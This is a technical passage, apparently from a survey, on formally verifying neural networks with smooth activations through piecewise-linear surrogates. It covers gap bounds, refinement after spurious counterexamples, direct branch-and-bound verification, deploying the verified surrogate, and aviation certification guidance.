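An output margin uses the largest gap that could occur anywhere in the region, even if the output is far below the limit where that gap occurs. Schwartz and colleagues avoid this by adding error variables to the mixed-integer program, so that the solver maximizes the output over the inputs and the neuron errors together. The original limit d then applies without a margin.

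In the running example, allowing four deviations of up to 0.02 each raises the maximum from 1.124 to about 1.167. This proves that the smooth network stays below 1.2 with 0.033 to spare, whereas adding the best output margin to the surrogate's maximum gives a bound of 1.194. The new bound is tighter because the second-layer segments have slopes of at most 0.5 near the peak, so first-layer errors have less effect there than the gap bound allows for.

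The output margin works with any verifier for g, including one that accepts only ordinary ReLU networks, and it keeps the search as small as possible. Error variables require a tool that accepts a bounded unknown at each neuron. Schwartz and colleagues note that mixed-integer and SMT solvers can do this directly, but that tools such as CROWN would need changes to their code. If the maximum of the enlarged program exceeds d, that alone does not refute the property, because the deviations that produce this output may not correspond to the errors of the real activations.

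### Comparison with δ-complete procedures

Solvers for smooth functions use a similar tolerance. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a procedure that searches bounded ranges for values satisfying a set of constraints. It returns either "unsat", which means that no values satisfy the constraints, or "δ-sat", which means that some values satisfy a weakened version in which every equation may be off by a chosen tolerance. We call this tolerance τ to avoid confusion with the gap bound.

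For verification, the constraints describe a counterexample, an input x with f(x) > d. "Unsat" then proves the specification, while "δ-sat" means only that f(x) > d − τ for some x. If the true maximum lies between d − τ and d, both answers are correct and the procedure may return either. The procedure can therefore raise a false alarm, but it never proves a false specification.

In the decidability proof, the tolerance removes the need to decide whether a number is exactly zero. For a single equation F(x) = 0, Gao and colleagues choose a grid so fine that F changes by less than τ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point, then compute F at every grid point to within τ/8. If a computed value is below τ/2 in absolute value, the true value is below 5τ/8 in absolute value, so the weakened equation has a solution. If every computed value is at least τ/2 in absolute value, then |F| is at least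 3τ/8 at the grid points and more than τ/8 everywhere else, so the exact equation has no solution. Practical solvers replace the grid, which would be enormous, with interval arithmetic and repeated splitting.

A surrogate with a complete verifier provides the same guarantee with τ = 2δ. If g never exceeds d − δ, the specification holds for f. Otherwise the verifier finds an x with g(x) > d − δ, so f(x) > d − 2δ. The additional test against d + δ identifies some of these alarms as definite violations.

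The two tolerances are comparable only if the formula treats the whole network as one function. If it gives each neuron its own equation, such as v = tanh(z), the solver may perturb every one of them by τ. Then τ acts as a neuron error, which later layers can amplify.

Gao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is still informative, because a system that a small perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument is reasonable when an engineer chooses τ to match the disturbances the system should tolerate. It is much weaker for a surrogate with δ = 0.09, because the gap bound measures the quality of the approximation and its analysis.

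### Verifying aircraft networks through compressed copies

Xiang and Shao tested the margin rule on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 ReLU networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, to score five manoeuvre advisories, and selects the one with the lowest score. Xiang and Shao replaced 27 of these networks with compressed ReLU networks that have two hidden layers of ten neurons. They bounded each output gap by merging the original network with its compressed copy, then verified the compressed networks with the unsafe region enlarged by the gap bound.

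The specification requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an approaching aircraft is directly ahead. At least one of the other four advisories must therefore score lower, so the safe set is a union. Enlarging the unsafe region handles this without a separate rule for each pair of scores.

Verifying the compressed networks settled 18 of the 27 cases and left nine uncertain. Verifying the original networks showed that six of those nine were safe and three were unsafe.

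| Result | Networks | Gap bounds | Total time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network proved safety | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| Uncertain, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| Uncertain, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

For the safe networks, the proof succeeded exactly when the gap bound was 0.0254 or less. The three unsafe networks had very small gap bounds, so a test for definite violations might have proved them unsafe, but Xiang and Shao transferred only proofs of safety.

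Verifying all the compressed networks took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine uncertain cases still required verifying the original networks, which took another 1,792 seconds. The total is therefore about 1,805 seconds, 19% less than verifying every original. The six networks that were safe but uncertain account for most of the original time, so the method mainly saved time on networks that were already fairly quick to verify.

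These times do not include computing the gap bounds. If that took more than about 16 seconds per network on average, there was no overall time saving. It may well have taken longer, since each merged network contains the whole original. That time would be easier to justify if one gap bound served many specifications on the same input region.

The experiment shows that the margin rule can decide real specifications, but it does not test replacing smooth activations. All the networks used ReLU activations, and the compressed copies had fewer layers and different weights. A piecewise-linear surrogate has as many neurons as the smooth network, so it does not offer the same reduction in verification time.

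### Statements about two runs

Some specifications compare the network's outputs on two inputs, such as a requirement that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most d whenever x and x′ are close. The surrogate's output can be off by δ on each input, so the surrogate must satisfy the requirement with d − 2δ in place of d. Robustness over all inputs is a property of pairs of runs, but Athavale and colleagues explain that robustness around one fixed input is a property of single runs, because the reference output is already known.

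When a specification has a condition, the condition must become weaker while the conclusion becomes stronger. Otherwise there could be inputs that meet the condition for f but not for g, and the proof about g would not cover them. Athavale and colleagues study two versions of confidence-based robustness that show the difference:

- In the asymmetric version, a confident classification must not change under a small perturbation, even if the second classification has low confidence. The surrogate needs a lower confidence threshold for the first input and a lead of more than 2δ for the second.
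- In the symmetric version, two nearby inputs must have the same class if both classifications are confident. Here it is enough to lower the threshold. With δ = 0.1, a smooth network that is at least 90% confident has odds of at least 9, so the surrogate's odds for the same class are at least 9/1.22 = 7.4, or 88% confidence. Proving the property for g at 88% therefore proves it for f at 90%.

Such a transfer usually fails without a confidence condition. Suppose a fairness rule requires that changing a sensitive attribute never move a score across zero. If the surrogate's score passes continuously from negative to positive within the region, it is zero at some inputs. At those inputs, the smooth network's score could have either sign however small the positive gap bound is, so the bound cannot rule out a change of decision.

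### Control loops

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, so the output gap enters at every step. A small difference in the first command changes the machine's state, which changes every command that follows, so one margin at the end is not enough.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, handle this by enlarging the set of possible commands at each step:

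1. Start with a set that contains every possible state of the machine.
2. Compute the surrogate's outputs for all these states.
3. Enlarge the set of outputs by the gap bound, so that it also contains the original controller's commands.
4. Compute all the states that these commands can produce by the next sampling time, and repeat.

The safety limit needs no added margin, because the computed states already include those of the original system. But the gap bound must hold for every input the controller can receive, so the argument fails if the enlarged states leave the region where the bound was proved.

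How far the differences accumulate depends on the dynamics. Suppose a command error of δ shifts the state by at most bδ within one step, and each step multiplies an existing shift by at most a. After n steps the shift is at most

bδ·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)).

With b = 0.01, δ = 1 and 300 steps, the total is 0.95 for a = 0.99, 3 for a = 1, and 18.8 for a = 1.01. The totals differ because each step shrinks earlier errors in a stable loop and amplifies them in an unstable one.

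Xiang and Shao applied the method to an adaptive cruise control system, in which a car must keep its distance from a braking car ahead. They replaced a ReLU controller that has five layers of 20 neurons with one that has two layers of five. The gap bound was 1.0234, in units of acceleration. Analysing three seconds of driving, or 300 steps, took 1.099 seconds with the small controller and 12.355 seconds with the original. These times also exclude computing the gap bound, which they did once in advance.

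Such a large gap was tolerable because the cars started at least 83 metres apart, while the required distance was about 52 metres. Without friction or any reaction from the controller, a constant error of 1.0234 in the commanded acceleration would shift the car's position by about 3.3 metres in three seconds.

The third step of the published algorithm mistakenly enlarges the outputs by half the gap bound. The full bound is necessary because the paper defines it as the largest distance between the two controllers' outputs. In the cruise control example, the computed states still enclosed those of the original controller, but the algorithm as written does not guarantee this.

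### Slopes and monotonicity

A bound on the difference between the surrogate's and the smooth network's outputs does not limit the difference between their slopes. The function 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from zero by more than 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Specifications that limit a network's gradient therefore need a separate bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients.

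The piecewise-linear replacements match the value of tanh more closely than its slope. The nine equal chords on [−2, 2] are within 0.0173 of tanh, but their slopes differ from its slope by as much as 0.16. Doubling the number of segments divides the error in value by about four, but the error in slope by only about two. The slope mismatch is larger with hard tanh. When a neuron's input is slightly above 1, its slope is zero in the surrogate but still about 0.42 with tanh. A verifier could therefore prove on the surrogate that one of the network's inputs has no effect on the output there, even though the slope of tanh is not zero.

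Monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output, fails to transfer for a similar reason. It compares the outputs at two inputs, and each output of f can differ from that of g by up to δ, so the tightened specification would require g to rise by at least 2δ whenever the input rises. A continuous function cannot do this for arbitrarily small increases. A proof that g is monotone shows only that raising the input never lowers f by more than 2δ.

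A minimum step size allows a stronger result. If the surrogate's output rises by at least 2δ whenever x₁ rises by 0.1 or more, the smooth network's output is no lower at the end of such a step than at the start, although it may dip in between.

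## What to do when the tightened specification fails

When the surrogate fails the tightened specification, the verifier returns an input on which it fails. Running the smooth network on that input takes almost no time and may show that the network violates the original property.

### Testing the counterexample

In the running example, the Lipschitz gap bound is 0.09, so the surrogate with nine equal chords must stay at or below 1.11. A verifier might return x = (1, −0.78), where the surrogate gives 1.121. The smooth network f gives 1.132 there, which is within the original limit of 1.2, so the counterexample is spurious and violates only the tightened specification. If f had exceeded 1.2, the property would be false, and a better approximation would not help. When f's value is very close to the limit, this comparison needs interval arithmetic, because rounding could put the computed value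 on the wrong side.

The smooth network can be safe at one input and still violate the property at another. If the original limit were 1.133, the network would pass at (1, −0.78), where its output is 1.1324, but fail near (1, −0.83), where its output peaks at 1.1337. A short gradient search on f, starting from the counterexample, would find that violation, so it is worth running before any repair that takes more work.

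Comparing the two outputs also helps explain the failure. Here they differ by only 0.011, and the surrogate's output is the lower one. The proof failed because the margin is eight times the actual gap at this input. No valid margin could be as small as 0.011, since the gap reaches at least 0.045 elsewhere, but with such a large mismatch, a tighter gap analysis is worth trying first. Here, keeping the signs lowers δ to 0.07 and proves the property with the same surrogate. If the two outputs had differed by nearly δ, a tighter analysis could not have helped much, and the surrogate would have to be more accurate.

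### Adding segments

Using eighteen equal segments per activation instead of nine reduces the neuron error to at most 0.005. The Lipschitz gap bound falls from 0.09 to about 0.023, and the surrogate's limit rises to 1.177. The proof is then certain to succeed, because the smooth network stays 0.066 below its limit, which is more than 2δ.

Ten segments would have been enough. They give a gap bound of 0.069 and a tightened limit of 1.131, and the surrogate peaks below that limit, at 1.121. With four activations, ten segments produce at most 10,000 linear cases, while eighteen produce up to 104,976. Adding segments gradually therefore makes sense.

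Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, built an early version of this loop. They enclosed the sigmoid in a row of boxes of width p and height p/4, which is the most the sigmoid can rise over that width. If the solver found a counterexample, their tool ran the real network on it. If the real network was safe there, the tool divided p by 1.1 and tried again. The test network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm from six joint angles. To show the cost of starting with narrow boxes, they proved the same property at three widths:

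| Box width | Box height | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 0.00125 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

The widest boxes were already enough to prove the property, so the extra precision didn't help. Chords would need far fewer pieces for the same accuracy. A sigmoid chord 0.32 wide has an error of at most 0.00125, which is the height of the narrowest boxes.

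The counterexample can also show which neurons need more segments. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) verifies a smaller network in which one neuron can stand for several original ones. After a spurious counterexample, it compares each original neuron's value with its stand-in's, multiplies the difference by the connection weight, and refines where the product is largest.

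The same comparison works for replaced activations. At (1, −0.78), the neuron that computes a1 is almost exact because its input lies close to a breakpoint. The error in a2 accounts for about 0.003 of the output difference, and each second-layer neuron accounts for about 0.004. Extra segments for a1 would not help at this input, but they could lower the gap bound, which depends on the largest error anywhere in the range.

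### Splitting the input region

Splitting the input region into boxes, which already tightened the gap bound near the network's peak, also gives each box its own margin. In the running example, the nine-chord surrogate exceeds its limit of 1.11 only in the box where x1 lies in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [−1, −0.6]. The second-layer slopes there are at most 0.68 and 0.82, which lowers the Lipschitz gap bound to about 0.073 and raises the surrogate's limit to 1.127. The surrogate's maximum is 1.124, so it meets the new limit. Two more boxes cover the rest of the region, where the surrogate stays below 1.10 and therefore passes with the original margin of 0.09.

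Smaller boxes also make the solver's task easier. In the first box, three of the four activations can use only two of their nine chords, and the fourth can use three. That leaves at most 24 linear cases instead of 6,561. Splitting can require too many boxes when a network has many inputs, so it mainly suits networks with few inputs, or cases where the counterexamples are confined to a small area.

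### Error variables in the query

Another repair is to replace the output margin with error variables, which give every neuron its own bounded deviation in the mixed-integer program:

v = σ̂(z) + ε,  −e ≤ ε ≤ e.

The original limit then applies without a margin because the program includes the smooth network's computation as one of its cases. For any input, each ε can be set to σ(z) − σ̂(z), where z is the smooth network's own pre-activation. Each ε is then at most e in size, and every v equals σ(z), so the smooth network's output cannot exceed the program's maximum. The error bounds and pre-activation ranges have to hold only for f, because the proof never uses the surrogate's own computation.

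For a chord surrogate, the program's maximum is at most the surrogate's maximum plus the Lipschitz margin. The chords are no steeper than the activation, so deviations of at most e cannot move the output by more than that margin. In the running example, this bound is 1.214, which is too high to prove the limit of 1.2, although the program's actual maximum is 1.167.

Schwartz and colleagues encode each segment with one binary variable and each neuron's deviation with one continuous variable, so including the deviations adds no binary choices. The search can still take longer, because the solver may discard a partial choice of segments only if no permitted combination of deviations leads to an unsafe output. With larger errors, the solver can discard fewer partial choices. Adding segments reduces the errors, so it can shorten the search even though it adds binary variables.

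An earlier paper, *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019), used only one segment, replacing each sigmoid with its tangent at the middle of the pre-activation range plus a bounded remainder. The result is a linear program with no binary variables, which is much faster to solve but less precise. On [−2, 2], for example, the tangent is 0.5 + 0.25z, and the sigmoid differs from it by up to 0.119.

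### Refining around a spurious counterexample

A counterexample from a program with error variables includes an input z and an output v for every neuron. If v differs from σ(z) for some neuron, we can add a constraint to the program that excludes that pair of values. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) proves that for S-shaped activations, a bound made of two straight pieces is always enough to exclude the pair.

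Suppose a counterexample gives a tanh neuron the input z = 1 and the output v = 0.74, while tanh(1) is 0.762. On the range [−2, 2], the new constraint can require v to lie on or above a bent line that passes through the curve at z = 1, with slope 0.82 to the left and 0.20 to the right. This line never rises above tanh on that range, so the constraint excludes the false output without excluding any of the neuron's true outputs.

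Wu and colleagues start with one line above and one below each sigmoid, and use Marabou, a solver for piecewise-linear networks, to search for counterexamples. In the first round they add up to 30 bent lines to exclude false counterexamples, and they double that limit in each later round. Excluding one false counterexample does not stop the solver from finding another nearby, so soundness alone does not ensure that refinement ends. Their main experiments attached classifiers to networks that generate realistic image changes such as shear and fog. In every configuration, refinement increased the largest change they could prove harmless.

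One of the refinement method's results on a standard benchmark appears to be wrong. The method reportedly proved 96 of 100 cases on a sigmoid network, but *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attack shows at most 92 can be true. The theorem covers only the algorithm, so a faulty implementation can still return false proofs.

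### An upper and a lower network

Two piecewise-linear networks can enclose the smooth network, one always above it and the other below. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) construct such a pair with ReLUs to bound the probabilities of a network's outputs when its inputs are random. They divide each activation's range where its curvature changes sign. Where the curve bends downwards, chords lie below it and tangents above, and the reverse is true where it bends upwards.

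For tanh on [0, 1], two chords that meet at z = 0.5 lie at most 0.023 below the curve. The tangents at 0 and 1 meet at z = 0.589, 0.060 above the curve.

The signs of the weights determine which approximation goes where. If T⁺ lies above tanh and T⁻ below it, and the same superscripts mark the bounds on a1 and a2, an upper network for the running example is

T⁺(a1⁺ + a2⁺) − 0.5·T⁻(a1⁻ − a2⁺).

The substitution is valid because both approximations are non-decreasing. If the upper network never exceeds 1.2, the smooth network meets its specification, and no separate bound on the gap is needed. If the lower network exceeds 1.2 at any input, the smooth network violates the specification. An ordinary ReLU verifier can check either condition.

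Kofnov and colleagues prove that both networks come arbitrarily close to the smooth one over the whole input region as the number of segments grows. Their theorem requires non-decreasing activations, which excludes GELU. The verifier also has to handle more neurons, because the upper network contains an upper and a lower version of a1. Using different versions for the two occurrences of a1 loses some of the cancellation between those occurrences, as interval arithmetic does.

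### Verifying the smooth network directly

The remaining option is to verify f without a surrogate. Shi and colleagues do this with GenBaB, which they have built into α,β-CROWN. GenBaB first encloses each activation between two lines and uses them to bound the output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it selects a neuron, splits its pre-activation range in two, and computes new bounds for each part. It repeats this until it has proved the property on every part or run out of time. Splitting tightens the bounds because the lines can fit more closely on a smaller range. For tanh on [−2, 2], the two parallel lines are 0.4 apart, and splitting the range at zero reduces the gap to 0.28 on each half.

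After several cuts, a neuron has a piecewise-linear enclosure much like a surrogate's. GenBaB creates pieces only where the proof requires them, so it can use many on one neuron and none on another. To choose a neuron, it estimates how much each cut would improve the output bound, using linear bounds stored from the first attempt. It takes the best cutting points from a table built once per network, which took 49 seconds to build for sigmoid, 55 for tanh and 82 for GELU.

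Shi and colleagues tested it on networks that classify small colour photographs, where each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. They removed the cases that basic CROWN could prove and those that an attack could disprove, and allowed 300 seconds for each remaining case. A selection of the results, out of 100 cases per network:

| Activation | Layers × neurons | Proved without cuts | Proved by GenBaB |
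|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Cutting the ranges roughly doubled the number of proofs on the smaller networks, but it left 90 of 100 cases undecided on the six-layer tanh network. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, the largest gain was from 62 proofs to 71, and two networks showed no improvement. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on those networks were too loose, possibly because nobody had trained them for robustness.

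GenBaB did better on a benchmark for planning power generation, which combines a neural network with nonlinear equations for the electrical grid. An attack disproved one of the 23 specifications, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without cuts, it proved only 16.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that their method of placing breakpoints could give GenBaB better cutting points. Any gain would probably depend on the activation. Using GenBaB's prepared table of cutting points instead of always cutting in the middle added at most one proof per network for sigmoid and tanh, but three to eight for GELU.

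The table minimises the area between the enclosing lines, which does not always give the best output bound. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the property holds if the output is positive. The lines with the smallest area gave an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values and so does not prove the property. Looser lines, tangent to the sigmoid at the ends of its range, gave [0.177, 5.817] and proved it. In the paper's tests of three existing tools on 20 networks, one tool gave the best results on 13 networks and another on the remaining seven.

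Another option is to choose the lines by their effect on the output. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive a formula that gives the height of a tangent to the sigmoid from the tangent's slope. A gradient method can then adjust the slopes at all neurons together to improve the final bound while keeping every line valid. They tested this without cutting any ranges, but it should be compatible with cutting.

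Spurious counterexamples can also guide direct verification. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the input that minimises the verifier's linear lower bound to decide where to branch. Finding this input needs no solver, because the sign of each coordinate's coefficient determines which end of its range to use.

### When a surrogate is still worthwhile

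For a few specifications on small input regions, a direct verifier that supports the network's activations is the better first choice. It doesn't need a bound on the gap between the surrogate and the network, and it can concentrate its precision where the proof requires it.

A surrogate remains useful when checking the property requires a solver that accepts only piecewise-linear functions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) compares the outputs for pairs of inputs. It uses Marabou, which guarantees termination only for piecewise-linear activations, so the paper replaces the sigmoid with linear segments whose error is at most 0.005.

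Schwartz and colleagues note that GenBaB prepares its cutting points for a fixed library of functions, which does not include the learned activation curves of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Interval arithmetic was the only existing method they found that they could apply to their networks unchanged, so their experiments do not show whether their method or GenBaB would be faster on a network that both can handle.

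Preparing the surrogate can also be worthwhile if it will be reused. Its segments, neuron errors and gap bound stay valid for any output limit and any region inside the original. If preparing them takes an hour, and each query then takes 10 seconds instead of 60 with a direct verifier, the surrogate saves time after 72 queries. Reuse helps only if the exact solver can finish those queries, so it would not have helped with the power-grid network that was too large for Schwartz and colleagues' solver.

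### Retraining the network

If the property is false, or true by too small a margin to prove, the network itself may have to change. Pulina and Tacchella used spurious counterexamples as extra training data for their robot-arm network. They wanted its output to stay within ±0.35 metres, but could prove only ±0.575. They labelled one counterexample with the correct position from a simulator, added it to the 141 training examples, and retrained the network. The new network provably stayed within ±0.40. Ten control networks, each trained with one random extra input instead, achieved bounds between ±0.47 and ±0.60. A second counterexample brought the proved bound to ±0.355.

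One study had no simulator, so it labelled the counterexamples with the network's own outputs. Retraining on them still reached a proved range of ±0.45. The study offers no theoretical explanation for the improvement, and adding an example sometimes made a previously proved range unprovable. Retraining also changes the weights, so the pre-activation ranges, the gap bound and any earlier proofs have to be redone for the new network.

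## Deploying the verified surrogate itself

Deploying the surrogate in place of the smooth network is a smaller change than retraining to make a proof possible, because it keeps the weights. The verifier then analyses the same function that is deployed, apart from rounding error, so the specification needs no margin for the difference between the smooth and piecewise-linear activations.

### A verdict without a margin

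In the running example, the surrogate with nine equal chords peaks at about 1.124, so if the developers ship it, they meet the limit of 1.2 with 0.076 to spare. The best proof for the smooth network had only 0.006 to spare, because the gap bound lowered the limit to 1.13. Shipping the surrogate also removes the undecided band, since the shipped network meets every limit at or above its maximum and violates every lower one. Any counterexample from the verifier is therefore a real failure.

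Deploying the surrogate itself makes some properties provable that could not be transferred to the smooth network. Monotonicity could not be transferred because the surrogate would have had to rise by 2δ for every small increase in the input. To prove monotonicity for the surrogate alone, a solver only has to check that the slope is nonnegative on every linear piece.

A much coarser surrogate can now pass too. For example, three straight pieces could replace each tanh, meeting the curve at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The neuron error e is then 0.082, so even the best gap bound for this example, 3.5e, is 0.287. A proof about the smooth network would need the surrogate to stay below 0.913, but it reaches 1.105. If the surrogate itself is deployed, 1.105 is within the limit, and the solver has at most 81 linear cases to check instead of 6,561.

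However, deploying the coarse network changes the outputs. At x = (0.5, 0), it returns 0.580 instead of the smooth network's 0.728, and the specification doesn't limit this difference. A poor surrogate can also introduce a violation. With hard tanh, the surrogate reaches 1.5 at (1, −1), where the smooth network is safe, so deploying it would turn a spurious counterexample into a real one.

### What earlier tests still show

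The developers measured accuracy, calibration and field behaviour on f, but they now deploy g. The gap bound limits how far some of those results can change. The margin rule for classification also applies in this direction, so g can choose a different class from f only where f's top two scores differ by at most 2δ.

Counting such inputs in the test set bounds the change in accuracy. Suppose f classifies 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly. Its lead is at most 2δ on 120 of the 10,000, and it classifies 80 of those correctly and 40 incorrectly. At worst g gets all 120 wrong, and at best it gets them all right, so its accuracy on this test set is between 96.2% and 97.4%. The count must also include any test inputs outside the region where δ holds.

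For a stored test set, it is easier to run g and measure its exact accuracy. The bound helps when nobody can repeat the measurement, for example when the logs of a field trial contain the scores but not the camera images. It also works without labels. If none of 10,000 independently drawn field inputs has a lead of 2δ or less, then with 95% confidence f and g disagree on at most 0.03% of inputs from the same source.

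Similar bounds apply to other measures. For a network that predicts one number, the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error each change by at most δ. Under softmax, a class's log-odds change by at most 2δ, so its probability changes by at most δ/2, or five percentage points for δ = 0.1. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, still needs to be measured again, because engineers usually compute it within bands of probability and a small shift can move many inputs into a neighbouring band.

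Field tests of a controller are the hardest to reuse. A recorded drive contains only the states that f's commands led to. With g in control, small differences in the commands can accumulate and produce a different trajectory. The developers need either new trials or an analysis that enlarges the set of commands by δ at every step.

### From breakpoints to code

Many verifiers and runtimes accept ReLU but not an arbitrary piecewise-linear activation. Schwartz and colleagues give an explicit conversion. They describe a continuous function with k pieces by its breakpoints (z_1, y_1) to (z_(k−1), y_(k−1)) and the slopes m_0 to m_(k−1) of its pieces, from left to right. The function then equals

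σ̂(z) = y_1 − m_0·ReLU(z_1 − z) + m_1·ReLU(z − z_1) + Σ_j (m_j − m_(j−1))·ReLU(z − z_j),

where j runs from 2 to k − 1. Left of z_1, only the term with m_0 is nonzero, and it gives a line of slope m_0 that ends at the first breakpoint. Right of z_1, the term with m_1 starts the next line. Each later breakpoint then activates one more ReLU, which changes the slope from m_(j−1) to m_j.

The three-piece tanh has breakpoints at (−1, −0.7616) and (1, 0.7616), slope 0.7616 between them and slope 0.2024 outside. The formula gives

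σ̂(z) = −0.7616 − 0.2024·ReLU(−1 − z) + 0.7616·ReLU(z + 1) − 0.5592·ReLU(z − 1).

At z = 2 this is −0.7616 + 2.2848 − 0.5592 = 0.9640, which equals tanh(2).

The conversion is unnecessary if the verifier supports the deployed activation. The exact method of Antal and colleagues accepts hard tanh, hard sigmoid and leaky ReLU. It also accepts the unit step, which is discontinuous and so cannot be written as a sum of ReLUs. They tested the method on a sonar classifier with 60 ReLU neurons, whose output passes through a hard sigmoid and a unit step. Each exact robustness query took between 0.1 and 206 seconds.

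The tails need more care in shipped code than in a proof. Within the verified region no pre-activation leaves its range, but a faulty sensor can deliver an input outside that region. At x = (10, −10), the three-piece network returns 2.24 because its outer pieces keep rising. The smooth network stays below 1.5 for every input. Holding each replacement constant beyond ±2 lowers the three-piece network's output at this point to 1.10 and keeps it below 1.45 everywhere. This adds two breakpoints per activation and leaves the proof unchanged.

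Published formulas can get the tails wrong. *Improving Neural Network Efficiency Using Piecewise Linear Approximation of Activation Functions* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) defines a piecewise-linear tanh that, as printed, stays at −1 throughout its first segment and then jumps to the curve. Past the last breakpoint, it keeps rising along the last segment. Both effects are tiny if the breakpoints span a wide range, but a verifier given a continuous version with flat tails would analyse a different function from the one in the code.

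A careful conversion has four steps:

1. Round the weights and the coefficients of the replacements to the shipped program's number format before verification, so that the verifier and the runtime read the same constants.
2. Write each replacement with operations that both of them support.
3. Export the network once, give the same file to both, and store a cryptographic hash of it with the proof.
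4. Compare the runtime's outputs with an independent evaluation of that file, for single activations and for the whole network.

The comparison must include points inside the segments, because chords agree with tanh at their endpoints. At z = 0.53, the three-piece function returns 0.404 and tanh returns 0.485.

### How the shipped function can stop matching the proof

A compiler that rewrites networks for speed might replace an approximate tanh with the library's own version. An export script can do the same if the configuration file still labels the layer "tanh". Either way, the program would compute the smooth network instead of the surrogate. With a limit of 1.13, for example, the nine-chord surrogate passes, but the smooth network reaches 1.134 and violates the limit. If the surrogate also meets the tightened specification, the proof covers both networks, so the developers are protected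 against this mistake.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, changes the weights, and even a small change invalidates the proof. The developers can either run the verifier again or use a paired analysis such as ReluDiff to bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs, which again requires the property to hold with a margin. Training code often still contains the smooth activations, so a routine update could ship f with new weights unless the release process repeats the conversion and the equality test.

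### Running cost

Straight segments avoid computing exponentials, but the program has to find the right segment for every input. Reddy and Gujral measured this trade-off in NumPy, a numerical library for Python, on ordinary processors. Their segments have equal width, so one division finds the segment, and the program looks up a stored value and slope. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on seven small data sets, 200 times each. A selection of the total times spent on activations and their gradients:

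| Data set | Tanh | Piecewise tanh | Sigmoid | Piecewise sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 15.71 s | 4.85 s | 4.36 s | 3.71 s |
| Synthetic | 3.83 s | 1.20 s | 1.05 s | 0.89 s |
| Digits | 1.51 s | 0.48 s | 0.42 s | 0.36 s |
| Wine | 0.13 s | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |

The piecewise tanh was about three times as fast as the original. For the sigmoid, Reddy and Gujral conclude in their abstract that the piecewise version is slower, but they measured it to be equally fast or up to 18% faster. They mention that the ordinary sigmoid ran faster on Windows, which may explain the contradiction. The two piecewise versions take similar times, so the gain depends mostly on how slow the original function is.

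These figures are for training, and they probably overstate the benefit for a large deployed network. On the housing data, tanh took 75% of the training time because the network has few weights per neuron. In wide layers, multiplications take most of the time. If activations account for 5% of a network's running time, making them three times as fast saves about 3%. Reddy and Gujral found little benefit in PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose built-in activations are already highly optimised. They found further obstacles on graphics processors.

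The amount of computation also depends on how the code evaluates the segments. A sum of ReLUs needs roughly one ReLU per piece, so a nine-piece tanh takes about nine. Optimally placed breakpoints are unevenly spaced, so code that looks up the segment can't find it with a single division, as it could with even spacing.

Special hardware can remove that last drawback. Reddy and Gujral cite Flex-SFU, an accelerator design by Reggiani, Andri and Cavigelli that interpolates between unevenly spaced breakpoints and substantially reduces delay and power consumption. Such a chip would only approximate the smooth network anyway, so it makes sense to give the surrogate the chip's breakpoints and verify that function, much as one would for an activation stored in a lookup table.

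### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators expect developers to show that a trained model keeps its behaviour on the way to the aircraft. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on board. Applicants should

- state how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's,
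- identify every conversion and optimisation after training and check its effect on behaviour,
- verify that these changes have not damaged the properties the model must keep, which EASA expects to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods,
- measure the inference model's performance on the test set.

EASA permits an optimisation during implementation if it leaves behaviour and performance unchanged within the stated tolerances. Otherwise the applicant takes the change back to the learning process and verifies it there. A proved δ below the tolerance would support treating the surrogate as a permitted optimisation, but the three-piece tanh would almost certainly have to go back to the learning process. The simplest plan is probably to replace the activations before the final verification of the trained model. Then g is the trained model, and all later comparisons are between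 g and the code that implements it.

EASA also asks applicants to assess differences between the training and target platforms, including their mathematical libraries. It waives this requirement if applicants verify all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. Deploying g removes one difference that an applicant would have to explain, but it is not enough by itself to qualify for the waiver, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic.

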